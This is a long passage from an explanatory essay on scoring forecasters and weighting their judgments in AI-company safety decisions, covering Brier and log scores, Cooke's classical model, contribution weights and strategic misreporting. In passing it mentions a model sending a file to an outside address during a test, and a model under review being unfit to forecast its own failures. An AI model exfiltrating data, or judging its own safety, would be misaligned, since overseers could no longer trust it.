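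The test would be a poor way to choose whose warnings to ignore. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a company that listened only to the top quarter would have missed a third of them. The test also includes some real forecasting questions, which nobody can score until the events have happened.

A company could shorten the testing for most people by using each person's results so far to choose their next test. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) developed such a procedure in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, using data from 170 people, and checked it on more than 1,000 others. The tests were more informative about weak forecasters than about strong ones.

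Tests are most useful before anyone has a track record. In the later tournament, Himmelstein and colleagues found that past performance predicted accuracy better than tests and questionnaires after as few as 20 questions had resolved. Among the volunteers, however, early performance mostly reflected effort. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts people made predicted their future accuracy better than their scores did.

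#### What written explanations reveal

If staff write a sentence or two explaining each forecast, the company can examine their reasoning too. Karvetski and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to grade 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project for 60 patterns of reasoning, giving each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for some and 2 for clear evidence. They then combined the grades into one score, choosing the combination that best predicted accuracy, and tested it on other forecasts. Grading all the explanations cost about $400, and half of them had 35 words or fewer.

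Accurate forecasters tended to give reasons that matched their numbers and to pay attention to timing. Less accurate ones tended to oversimplify, or to rely on the details of a case without comparing it to similar cases. Extreme confidence and looking only for supporting evidence were also signs that an individual forecast would be less accurate.

Track records were more useful than explanations for judging forecasters. Past accuracy correlated at 0.70 with a forecaster's accuracy the next season, compared with 0.55 for the explanation score. For judging a single forecast, the explanation score did slightly better than past accuracy (0.16 against 0.13). Neither number is high, but chance has a large effect on any one outcome, so no measure could predict it very well.

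Bad explanations were much easier to recognize than excellent ones. Across nine equal groups of single forecasts, ranked by how well they were explained, accuracy improved markedly from the worst group to the third-worst, then barely changed. A safety committee could use grades of the explanations to decide which forecasts need a second look, but not to choose which of two well-argued memos to believe.

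Human readers did worse than the language model. Forecasters in the tournament had rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness without seeing the probabilities. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model's grades. Readers strongly preferred longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a newer set of forecasts, human ratings were about as good as the model's grades for judging single forecasts, but still much worse for judging forecasters. Executives who choose between warnings by reading them are probably also swayed by length.

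All of these people wrote their explanations without knowing that a machine would look for particular patterns. Employees who knew this could ask an AI to add those patterns, so a company would have to keep checking that the grades predict accuracy.

### What staff have to beat

A forecaster's good score shows skill only if it beats the score the company could have gotten without the forecaster, for example by assuming the new model would misbehave at the previous model's rate or by using a simulation's forecast.

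AI has made the standard for showing skill much higher. By autumn 2026, AI forecasters were matching or beating top human forecasters on ordinary questions. A company can have an AI forecaster answer every question in its system, which gives it a common baseline for comparing people who answered different questions. It can then measure how much each employee adds to the AI's forecast.

A *contribution score* measures how much a person adds to a combined forecast by comparing its accuracy with and without them. To explain its appeal, Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom agree and one of whom disagrees. Ordinary scores don't distinguish between the twenty, but the one who disagrees may be the only person with new information.

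Someone can be less accurate than the AI and still improve its forecasts when the two are averaged. Suppose the AI gives 40% to an event that happens and 10% to one that doesn't, for an average Brier score of 0.185. Ana gives the same events 90% and 65%, and scores 0.216, which is worse. The average of their forecasts, 65% and 37.5%, scores 0.132, which is better than either.

Contribution scores can reward exaggeration. If the AI says 10% and Ana believes 30%, the average of the two will equal 30% only if she says 50%. If a company pays her for improving the average, she has an incentive to overstate her belief.

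It is safer to ask Ana for one forecast before she sees the AI's forecast and another afterward, as the company could do with a simulation's forecast. The company would then subtract the AI's score on the question from the score of her second forecast. Like subtracting colleagues' scores, this gives her no reason to exaggerate. If she has nothing to add, she can repeat the AI's forecast, and the difference will be zero.

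Small improvements on a good baseline take a long time to prove. If the AI forecasts 10%, Ana forecasts 15%, and 15% is right, the formula shows that it takes about 245 independent questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in Ana's favor. Large disagreements are more informative, so the company should look separately at the questions where Ana moved far from the AI's forecast.

The company also has to make the comparison fair. If Ana has seen internal test results and the AI hasn't, she may be ahead only because she has better access. That is still useful to know, but giving the AI the same documents would show whether her judgment adds anything. The company should use the same version of the AI throughout each round of questions, since an upgrade halfway through would make everyone seem to get worse compared with it. The company also shouldn't use the model under review to forecast that model's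 own failures.

### Does general skill carry over to a specialist's field?

An employee's skill at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting security breaches. Within world politics, forecasting skill seems to be quite general. Mellers and colleagues, whom AI Impacts quotes, sorted questions by region, format and how long they stayed open. In each case, people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying skill explained a large part of the differences between people.

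The evidence that forecasting skill carries over is weaker when questions fall outside an expert's specialty. In Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, as summarized by Atanasov and Himmelstein, the correlation between performance inside and outside an expert's specialty was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Skill carried over better from short-term questions to long-term ones, with correlations of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination, which is mildly encouraging for a company that can score only questions that resolve soon.

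Comparisons between specialists and practiced generalists have had mixed results. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that a group of practiced forecasters on Metaculus appeared to have beaten experts in modelling infectious diseases on several questions about the pandemic. Specialists have done better on AI. In a tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI models later achieved on three tests, while domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. However, all three results reflect the same rapid progress in AI, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent questions would be.

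A company can test whether forecasting skill carries over between fields by labeling its questions by field and checking how well its staff's scores in one field predict their scores in another. Other people's tournaments can't settle this for its own staff. If the link is strong, Ana's record on security questions is good evidence of how well she will forecast biological misuse. If it is weak, the company should start by assuming she is close to average on biology questions, however well she has done in other fields. If it is moderate, the company can shrink her few biology scores toward what her overall record predicts, and rely on them more as she answers more biology questions.

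## Turning scores into weights

Ana's company gave her twice Ben's weight because she had the better record, but it had no reason to choose two rather than 1.2 or ten. Several formulas turn scores into weights, and the choice between them can determine whether a release goes ahead. Any formula worth using has to produce more accurate forecasts than a simple average of everyone's forecasts, which needs no records.

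### Why a plain average is hard to beat

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. For the Brier score, the size of the benefit is exact:

Brier score of the average forecast = average of the individual Brier scores − average squared distance of the individual forecasts from their average

The last term reduces the score unless everyone agrees. The average forecast therefore always does at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, and it gains most when they disagree. The individual scores of the alarmist, the skeptic, the base-rate forecaster and the discriminating forecaster average 0.147 on the 40 questions they all answered. The average of their forecasts scores 0.089, which is better than everyone except the discriminating forecaster. A company can get this benefit from a small group. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea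 and colleagues, 2020) reports that groups of five to 12 people typically improve on individual judgments, and that adding more people helps less and less.

Unequal weights can do better than equal ones, but only if the company knows the right weights fairly accurately. Suppose Ana's squared error averages 1 and Ben's averages 1.5, their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The ideal weights are 60% for her and 40% for him, which give their combined forecast an average squared error of 0.6. Equal weights are only slightly worse, at 0.625. But the company has to estimate the weights from a limited record, and if it misses the ideal by 20 percentage points in either direction, the error rises to 0.7. Equal weights are better unless the company can get within 10 points of the ideal. Economists have often found that simple averages match or beat carefully estimated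 weights, a result they call the *forecast combination puzzle*.

The plain average does have a weakness, which is that one extreme person can pull it a long way. The median is much less sensitive to this. (With four people, it is the midpoint between the middle two.)

| Method, on the panel's 40 questions | Brier score | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.089 | −13.2 |
| Average without the alarmist | 0.075 | −10.1 |
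| Median | 0.069 | −9.6 |
| Discriminating forecaster alone | 0.062 | −8.7 |

The median forecast is nearly as accurate as the best forecaster's, and an organization can use it without knowing who the best forecaster is. But relying on the median would also mean ignoring a lone person who was right to be alarmed. If Ana says 90% and three colleagues each say 2%, the median is 2%.

### Cooke's classical model

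The *classical model*, which Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book, is probably the most thoroughly tested way of basing weights on performance. It deals with quantities, such as how many of the next 100,000 replies will misstate a tool's output. Each expert gives a median and two outer figures, the 5th and 95th percentiles, which should enclose the true value 90% of the time. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the formulas for a version with five percentiles. With three, the steps are:

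1. **Calibration questions.** The experts answer about ten questions from their field. They don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.

2. **Statistical accuracy.** An expert's three figures divide the possible values into four intervals. The true values should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares these expected shares, *p*, with the actual shares, *s*, over *N* questions:

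   *r* = 2*N* × sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an *r* at least this large. The analyst looks it up in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A value near zero means the expert's ranges are very unlikely to be well calibrated.

3. **Information.** This score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's figures and the true value, then usually extends it by 10% at each end. If *b* is the share of that range that each of the expert's intervals covers, then

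   information = average over questions of the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*b*)

4. **Weight.** The analyst multiplies the two scores. An expert whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight, and the analyst scales the other weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Ana's 90% ranges contain the true value on eight of ten questions, with one miss on each side and the rest evenly split around her medians. Her statistical accuracy is 0.83. Ben's ranges contain only four of the ten, with three misses on each side, and his statistical accuracy is 0.0018. Even if his narrower ranges give him an information score of 1.5 to her 0.5, she gets about 150 times his weight. Cooke intended statistical accuracy to dominate so that nobody could make up for bad calibration by sounding precise.

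The cut-off is there to encourage honesty, since with it experts get their best long-run score by stating their true beliefs. The theory doesn't determine how high to set it. Analysts can choose the level that gives the combined forecast the best score, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. They can also use a conventional level such as 0.05, or one low enough to include everybody.

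A company that collects yes-or-no forecasts would have to adapt the model, and Cooke's emphasis on calibration may not suit it. Cooke opposes weighting people by adding up scores like Brier's. In his example, two experts each forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days, giving 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first expert is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second expert gets the better quadratic score, but Cooke warns against basing decisions on such inaccurate probabilities.

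The second expert, however, is better to follow under the cost-loss rule. If a company takes precautions whenever the forecast is above 20%, it will take them on 800 days with either expert. It will be unprepared on 20 rainy days if it follows the first expert and on none if it follows the second. At every other threshold, the second expert does at least as well as the first. Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding which warnings to investigate, though calibration matters more to an engineer who feeds experts' ranges directly into a model of an accident.

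### Do the weights work on new questions?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in all but one. But the test was *in-sample*, meaning that it used the same questions to set the weights and to evaluate them, which unfairly favored performance weights.

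Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether performance weights also beat equal weights on questions that weren't used to set them. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights, and used them to predict the answer to that question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to performance weights would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

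In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) objected that Clemen's test is biased. Removing a question shifts weight toward the experts who answered it badly, who are the least able to predict it. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert always gives heads an 80% chance, another always gives it 20%, and half of the tosses are heads. Their records are equally good, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one toss that landed tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for that toss gives tails only a 32% chance. The bias is real, though the example also shows how much one question can change the weights.

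Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each, split the questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. That would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they weren't, because each study supplied two of them with the same experts. Other researchers removed one question at a time and got mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the work to 40.

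Colson and Cooke's test on new questions is more convincing. They set the weights using 80% of a study's calibration questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good. The model's score multiplies statistical accuracy by information. Performance weights typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set them, but only 1.4 times as high on new questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

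Weights based on past scores outperformed equal weights overall because they gave narrower ranges. On new questions, their statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. That loss is modest, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. But a company worried about rare, very bad outcomes might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

The benefit is also smaller for people who only want a best guess. In an in-sample comparison, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weights did. When they instead combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights and took the median of the result, the errors were only about 1.13 times as large. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average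 of their medians was 533, but combining their full ranges gave a figure close to 200 with or without performance weights. A company may therefore gain more by asking for ranges than by weighting experts by performance.

The weights can be very unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. There are 560 ways to leave out three of those questions and set the weights with the other 13. Eight experts got some weight in at least one of these cases, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the analyst left out.

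Some experts are consistently better than others, though. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study, to simulate panels in which nobody was consistently better. On average statistical accuracy, 20 of the 49 real panels scored above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But they estimate that the differences might be random in about a fifth of the studies. Performance weights helped much more when a panel included someone with excellent statistical accuracy.

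A company can't assume that weighting will improve its own staff's forecasts. Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and found that it could improve them, but that nobody could guarantee this in advance. It is sensible to calculate both equal-weight and weighted forecasts for a year, and to use the weighted ones only if they do better on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

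### Weights from the log score

A company that already keeps log scores can turn them directly into weights:

weight ∝ exp(rate × total log score)

The *rate* controls how quickly good forecasters gain weight. At a rate of 1, the weighting follows Bayes' rule, starting from equal odds on who is right. Internal prediction markets similarly give good forecasters more weight, since people who bet well have more money for their next bets.

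Suppose the four panel members now assess a new risk.

| Forecaster | Total log score | Weight at rate 1 | Weight at rate 0.25 | Forecast for the new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating forecaster | −8.7 | 99% | 67% | 20% |
| Base-rate forecaster | −13.0 | 1% | 23% | 5% |
| Skeptic | −16.4 | 0.04% | 10% | 1% |
| Alarmist | −35.0 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 60% |

With equal weights, the pooled forecast is 21.5%. At a rate of 0.25 it is about 15%, and at a rate of 1 it is just under 20%. If the company delays any release with a forecast above 20%, it would delay this one under equal weights but go ahead under either set of performance weights.

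At a rate of 1, the company is relying almost entirely on one person after 40 questions. This happens because Bayes' rule assumes that one of the four has exactly the right probabilities and only needs to be identified. But each of them is partly wrong, and relying on one person keeps their errors from canceling out. The discriminating forecaster's 76-to-1 lead over the base-rate forecaster is also fragile, since a single different outcome could have cut it to about 8 to 1.

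A lower rate makes sense when questions share a cause. Ana's 60 questions carried about as much information as 16 independent ones. Counting each at full value would exaggerate the evidence by a factor of 3.7, so a reasonable rate for her company would be 1/3.7, or 0.27. A rate of 0.25 gives the discriminating forecaster about three times the weight of the base-rate forecaster, which is easier to defend than 76 times.

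These weights come with a mathematical guarantee. Imagine that the company divides a fund equally among *n* gamblers, each of whom follows one forecaster in the even-odds bets described earlier. However badly the others do, the fund ends up with at least 1/*n* of what the best gambler would have made with all the money. The fund's combined bets match the pooled forecast at a rate of 1, because each gambler's share of the money equals the forecaster's weight. Taking logarithms gives

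total log score of the pooled forecast ≥ best individual's total log score − ln(*n*)

Computer scientists call the shortfall *regret*. For four people and a rate of 1, it can't exceed ln(4), or 1.4, no matter how many questions there are or how they turn out. At a lower rate, the limit is ln(*n*) divided by the rate, where *n* is the number of people, so for four people it is 5.5 at a rate of 0.25. The company doesn't have to know in advance who is good, and a large panel raises the limit only slightly, to 3.9 for 50 people at a rate of 1.

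The guarantee assumes that each question resolves before anyone forecasts the next, but a company may ask ten questions about a release at once. It also compares the pool only with the best individual, and a simple rule can sometimes do better than the weights. On the panel's questions, a pool that started with equal weights and updated them at a rate of 1 after each question would have a total log score of −10.0. The median, which ignores past scores, would have a total of −9.6.

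### Contribution weights and small groups

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) bases weights on contribution scores, which compare the group's accuracy with and without each person. The method drops everyone whose contribution is zero or negative and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions. A person scores highest by being right when the group is wrong. On a website where 1,233 volunteers forecast current events, this method was more accurate than both the plain average and an average weighted by people's own past scores. It also worked on professional economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank over 13 years. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a geopolitical tournament that lasted several years.

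Contribution weights can favor a worse forecaster over a better one, though they appeal to safety teams because they reward people who are right against the crowd. On the panel's questions, they give the discriminating forecaster 53% of the weight, the skeptic 34%, the base-rate forecaster 13% and the alarmist nothing. The skeptic gets more than twice the weight of the base-rate forecaster, despite scoring worse and making the forecasts that would have cost a cautious company the most. This happens because the skeptic's very low numbers offset the alarmist's very high ones. Once the method drops the alarmist, a fresh calculation shows that the skeptic makes the group worse. A company that uses contribution weights should therefore recalculate them every time it removes someone.

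A simpler option is to select a small group and average its forecasts. Colson and Cooke point out that the Good Judgment Project, by relying on its superforecasters, effectively gave zero weight to 98% of its participants. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* puts the superforecasters' advantage over the intelligence community at about 30%, although they also worked in elite teams. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) ranked forecasters by comparing their forecasts with other people's, without using outcomes, and then averaged the forecasts of the top tenth, or of the top ten people if that was more. Across 14 sets of forecasts, this was more consistently accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts.

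Selecting the best forecasters needs only a rough ranking and keeps much of the benefit of averaging. A company with 50 forecasters could select ten, but one with eight can't leave out many. Since identifying the worst forecasters is easier than ranking the good ones, a small company would do better to leave out one or two people with clearly bad records and weight the others equally.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

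In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared ways of combining forecasts over two seasons of a tournament. They randomly assigned people to trade in a prediction market or state probabilities in polls. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls in both seasons. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and then adjusted the pooled probabilities. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much weighting by track record contributed.

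One common adjustment is *extremizing*, which moves the pooled probability away from 50%. Wang and colleagues use a version that averages people's log-odds and doubles the result:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = 2 × average of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The reasoning is that each forecaster is properly cautious because they have only part of the evidence. If five people have five different reasons to say 70%, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident, so the formula raises their 70% to 84%.

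This formula can badly understate rare dangers. If everyone says 10%, it gives 1.2%, and a company that acts on risks above 2% would do nothing. The formula treats 50% as the starting point, but a forecaster who says 10% about a 1-in-100 event is giving a warning. A safer version moves the forecast away from the base rate instead. If the base rate is 10%, a unanimous forecast of 10% stays at 10%, and a unanimous 20% becomes 36%. Even this version is justified only if the forecasters have different evidence. If they have all read the same test report, their agreement adds much less.

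For the panel's new risk, the choice of method makes a large difference:

| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 21.5% |
| Log-score weights, rate 1 | 19.8% |
| Log-score weights, rate 0.25 | 14.8% |
| Median | 12.5% |
| Contribution weights | 11.6% |
| Average log-odds, doubled | 1.4% |

Someone who wants a particular decision can probably find a respectable weighting formula that supports it, so the company should choose its formula before it sees the forecasts and keep it for at least a year.

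### What a weight should govern

A weight can affect the pooled probability that triggers a decision or how soon somebody investigates a warning. If Ben gets no weight in the pool, the company still has a forecast from everyone else, but if his warnings have no priority in the review queue, perhaps nobody will ever read them.

For the queue, the cost of checking matters as much as the person's record. A company could rank warnings by how much loss it can expect to avoid for each hour of work:

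priority = probability × loss avoided / hours needed to check

Suppose Ana warns of a flaw that would cost $10 million. Given her good record, the company puts the probability at 20%. Checking would take 40 hours, so her warning is worth $50,000 per hour of checking. The alarmist warns of a different flaw that would also cost $10 million. He puts the probability at 60%, but the company discounts this to 5% because of his record. If checking takes only four hours, his warning is worth $125,000 per hour, and the company should check it first.

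Track records are most useful for warnings that take a lot of time and resources to check. They can also help when a dozen warnings arrive in the week before a release and the team can look at only three. In quieter weeks, the company could promise that an engineer will read every warning within, say, five working days, and use track records only to choose which ones to read that day.

### Should everyone keep some weight?

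The best argument for a minimum weight is that a person with a poor record may know the one fact that matters. Cooke says that experts who get no weight in his model are not "rejected", because a smaller group already captures what they had to offer, and the study still records their reasons. That is plausible when 20 scientists have read the same literature, but much less so when one engineer has noticed something odd in a log file that nobody else has opened.

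A minimum weight also protects people from bad luck and lets them regain influence if they improve. At a rate of 1, the alarmist has about four trillionths of the discriminating forecaster's weight. Even if he became an excellent forecaster tomorrow, he would have to make up 26 points of log score to catch up. The company could also solve this by gradually discounting old questions. Some practitioners prefer to give every expert some weight. Cooke says that Willy Aspinall, who has run many studies with the classical model, does this by setting a low cut-off. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but acknowledges that it has worked well in practice.

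The argument against a minimum is that it lets predictable errors into every decision. If the alarmist says 60% about everything and is guaranteed 5% of the weight, he adds three percentage points to every pooled forecast. A company with a 2% threshold would then hold every release, whatever anyone else thought. And if 50 people are each guaranteed 1%, half of the total weight no longer depends on anyone's record.

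A minimum weight also handles decisive evidence poorly. Suppose the other three panel members put a risk at 1%, and the alarmist, who has found proof of the flaw, puts it at 99%. With 5% of the weight, he raises the pooled forecast only to about 6%, which is too low if he is right and too high if he is guessing.

It is better to keep the fact separate from the forecast. If the alarmist reports that the model sent a file to an outside address during a test, he should attach the log and instructions for repeating the test. An engineer can rerun it that afternoon, and the company loses only a few hours if the result is different. If the result is the same, everyone should see the evidence and make a new forecast.

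A company therefore doesn't need a minimum weight in the pool if it guarantees that someone will read every warning and tests whatever evidence it can.

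## How people behave when scores bring influence

A proper scoring rule gives Ana her best expected score when she reports what she believes. But once her company uses scores to decide how much influence people get, she may care more about influence than about her score, and reporting something other than what she believes can then serve her better.

### When only the top score counts

Suppose the company will give a seat on its release committee to whichever of Ana and Ben better answers one last question: will a model leak a customer's file? Ana thinks the chance is 20% and expects Ben to say 10%. If she says 20%, she beats him only if a file leaks, but if she says 5%, she beats him whenever none does.

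| Ana's forecast | Expected Brier score | Chance of beating Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (her real belief) | 0.160 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.183 | 80% |

She quadruples her chance of winning by giving a worse forecast, and the company ends up thinking the model is safer than she believes it is. This example adapts one from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) had already shown that someone who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%.

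An honest forecaster can even have no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, 2021) give an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%, and Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses even though her forecast is correct.

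People do play real contests this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests. He told Kaggle that he had modeled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. A blog post that reprints part of the interview, *wisdom of week 20* (2017), gives his estimated chance of finishing in the top five as 15% with an honest entry and 25% with his optimized submission, though he used two entries to reach the 25%.

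Asking more questions doesn't always solve the problem. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by moving toward the others. Suppose Ana's colleagues know nothing and say 50% on all ten questions, while she knows which answer is likelier each time and that it has an 80% chance. If she says 80%, she wins as long as she misses no more than three questions, which gives her an 88% chance. If she says 65%, she can miss four and still win, so her chance rises to 97%, though her expected Brier score gets worse. She gains less from this as her lead grows. With 32 questions and a 90% chance on each, she would win about 99.9% of the time by being honest. Monroe and colleagues also found that two rivals stay roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and neither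 can predict the other's answers well.

A company can create a contest like this unintentionally, for example by letting only its ten best forecasters into the pool. People just below tenth place then gain by gambling, while those safely above it gain by hedging. The gamblers will sometimes get in. Even when nobody games the scores, Aldous (2019) found in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the winner of a large tournament is less likely to be one of its best forecasters than most people would expect.

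The company can detect the problem by including practice questions that don't count toward selection. If someone is overconfident only on the questions that count, the contest is probably the reason.

### Drawing lots

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed, non-random rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the single best strategy. They propose a lottery instead. After a question resolves, each of *n* people gets

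chance of winning = (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score) / *n*

*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the idea of scoring people relative to the average of the others. A person's chance of winning falls linearly as their Brier score rises, so the prediction that gives them the best expected score also gives them the best chance of winning. In Ana's contest with Ben, she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports her honest probability and a 49.4% chance if she says 5%.

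Those figures also show that the lottery barely favors the better forecaster. When there are many questions, the company can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. That keeps people honest only if they believe the questions are unrelated, but Carla's four questions are related because they all concern one reward. By the formulas of Frongillo and colleagues, a company using this version might also need about 200,000 questions to be 95% sure of choosing someone within 0.1 Brier points of the best of 50 people. An ordinary contest would need about 1,400 if everyone were honest. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, so a real company could manage with fewer. Frongillo and colleagues offer a compromise in which each person's chance of winning changes only gradually with their total score. People may still misreport slightly, but the method needs close to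 the number of questions an ordinary contest does.

In *WOMAC* (2025), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues report that, as far as they know, no serious competition has used either method, partly because organizers don't want chance to pick the winner. Engineers would probably object even more to losing influence by chance. *WOMAC* proposes scoring people against the best combination of their colleagues' forecasts, which the organizer works out after the outcomes are known. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% is compared with an estimate of perhaps 4% rather than with 100%. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted later accuracy better than ordinary scores did. But Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that the method keeps people honest. Like other scores based on agreement with colleagues, it could also penalize an engineer who was alone in spotting a flaw.

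### Weights that keep people honest

A company that only wants to set weights can do so without picking a winner. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies experts who want as much weight as possible. If the company cuts each person's weight after every question by a percentage proportional to their Brier score, experts do best by forecasting honestly. If the cut is based on the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead, they again have a reason to exaggerate.

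Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) object in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that a person's influence depends on their share of the total weight, since nobody gains influence if everyone's weight doubles. When people care about their share, even the Brier version can reward misreporting, because the outcome also changes everyone else's weight.

Weights based on the log score have the same flaw. Suppose ten people have equal weight. Ana believes a risk has a 40% chance of occurring, her nine colleagues all say 10%, and she wants to maximize her expected share of the total weight after this question is scored.

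| How the company updates weights | Ana's best answer |
|---|---|
| Log score, rate 1 | 100% |
| Log score, rate 0.25 | 51% |
| Freeman and colleagues' rule | 40% |

The forecaster's share jumps if the event happens, because all nine colleagues lose weight at once, and she loses only her own small share if it doesn't. At a rate of 1, saying 100% gives her an expected share of 21%, compared with 16% if she gives her honest estimate.

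Freeman and colleagues' rule avoids this:

new share = old share × (1 − rate × (own Brier score − weighted average Brier score))

The shares still add up to 1, and Ana's share now changes linearly with her own Brier score. At a rate of 0.5, her expected share is 10.4% if she is honest and 8.8% if she says 100%.

The rule seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. On forecasts of American football games, with 267 games in a season, it did almost as well as a similar standard rule, though both did worse than the best method available. Its mathematical guarantee is much less reassuring. For ten people and 60 questions, it ensures only that the company's average Brier score will be at most 0.39 worse than the best individual's, and anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%.

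The rule also guarantees honesty only from people who look no further ahead than their share after the next question. Someone who plans further ahead can still gain by misreporting, although the gains were negligible in the examples that Freeman and colleagues tried. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) removes this incentive by using repeated lotteries, which bring back the randomness that organizers dislike.

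A company worried about small risks can use the same rule with the log score, as long as it sets a minimum probability and rescales the scores from 0 to 1. That is probably the best choice if staff know how the weights work and care about them. Few employees would work out by hand which misreport would gain them the most weight, but any of them could ask an AI model.

### Swaying a single decision

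No weighting rule helps much when someone mainly wants to change one decision. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention that weather forecasters who serve the public have reported a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people hate being surprised by rain.

At Ana's company, her forecast counts twice as much as Ben's, and a pooled forecast above 20% delays the release. Ben forecasts 6%. If Ana reports the 24% she believes, the pooled forecast is 18% and the model ships. If she reports 28%, the pooled forecast is 20.7% and the company delays the release. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0016 on that question, or about 0.00003 averaged over sixty questions. She may avoid even that penalty, because a delay voids the question.

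A cluster of pooled forecasts just above the threshold suggests that people are exaggerating to cross it, especially if they revised their answers after seeing everyone else's. The company can make small exaggerations less useful by replacing the single threshold with a sliding scale, such as one extra day of testing for each percentage point above 10%.

### Following the crowd or standing out

Concern for reputation can pull forecasts toward what everyone already expects. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) uses a model to explain why. To illustrate, suppose everyone expects 10 incidents next quarter, but Ana has seen test results that, taken alone, point to 20. She trusts both equally, so her honest forecast is 15.

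If she reports 15, a manager who assumes she is honest can work backward and conclude that her private information pointed to 20. But she will look well informed only if that information turns out to be close to the truth, and her best guess at the truth is 15. She therefore reports 12.5, so that the manager will conclude her information pointed to 15. If managers know she has this incentive, they stop assuming her reports are honest. In the model, they can then learn little more from her report than whether her estimate is above or below the general expectation.

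In a contest, forecasters instead gain by departing from the consensus. If the outcome is close to what everyone expected, many people will have guessed it and the competition will be stiff. Forecasters therefore put too much weight on their private information.

People who exaggerate tend to make their high forecasts too high and their low ones too low, while people who herd tend to do the opposite. To check for this on yes-or-no questions, the company could collect the cases where an AI forecaster's estimate was about 10% and Ana's was about 30%. If those events happen 20% of the time, she is overstating her disagreement, and if they happen 45% of the time, she is holding back.

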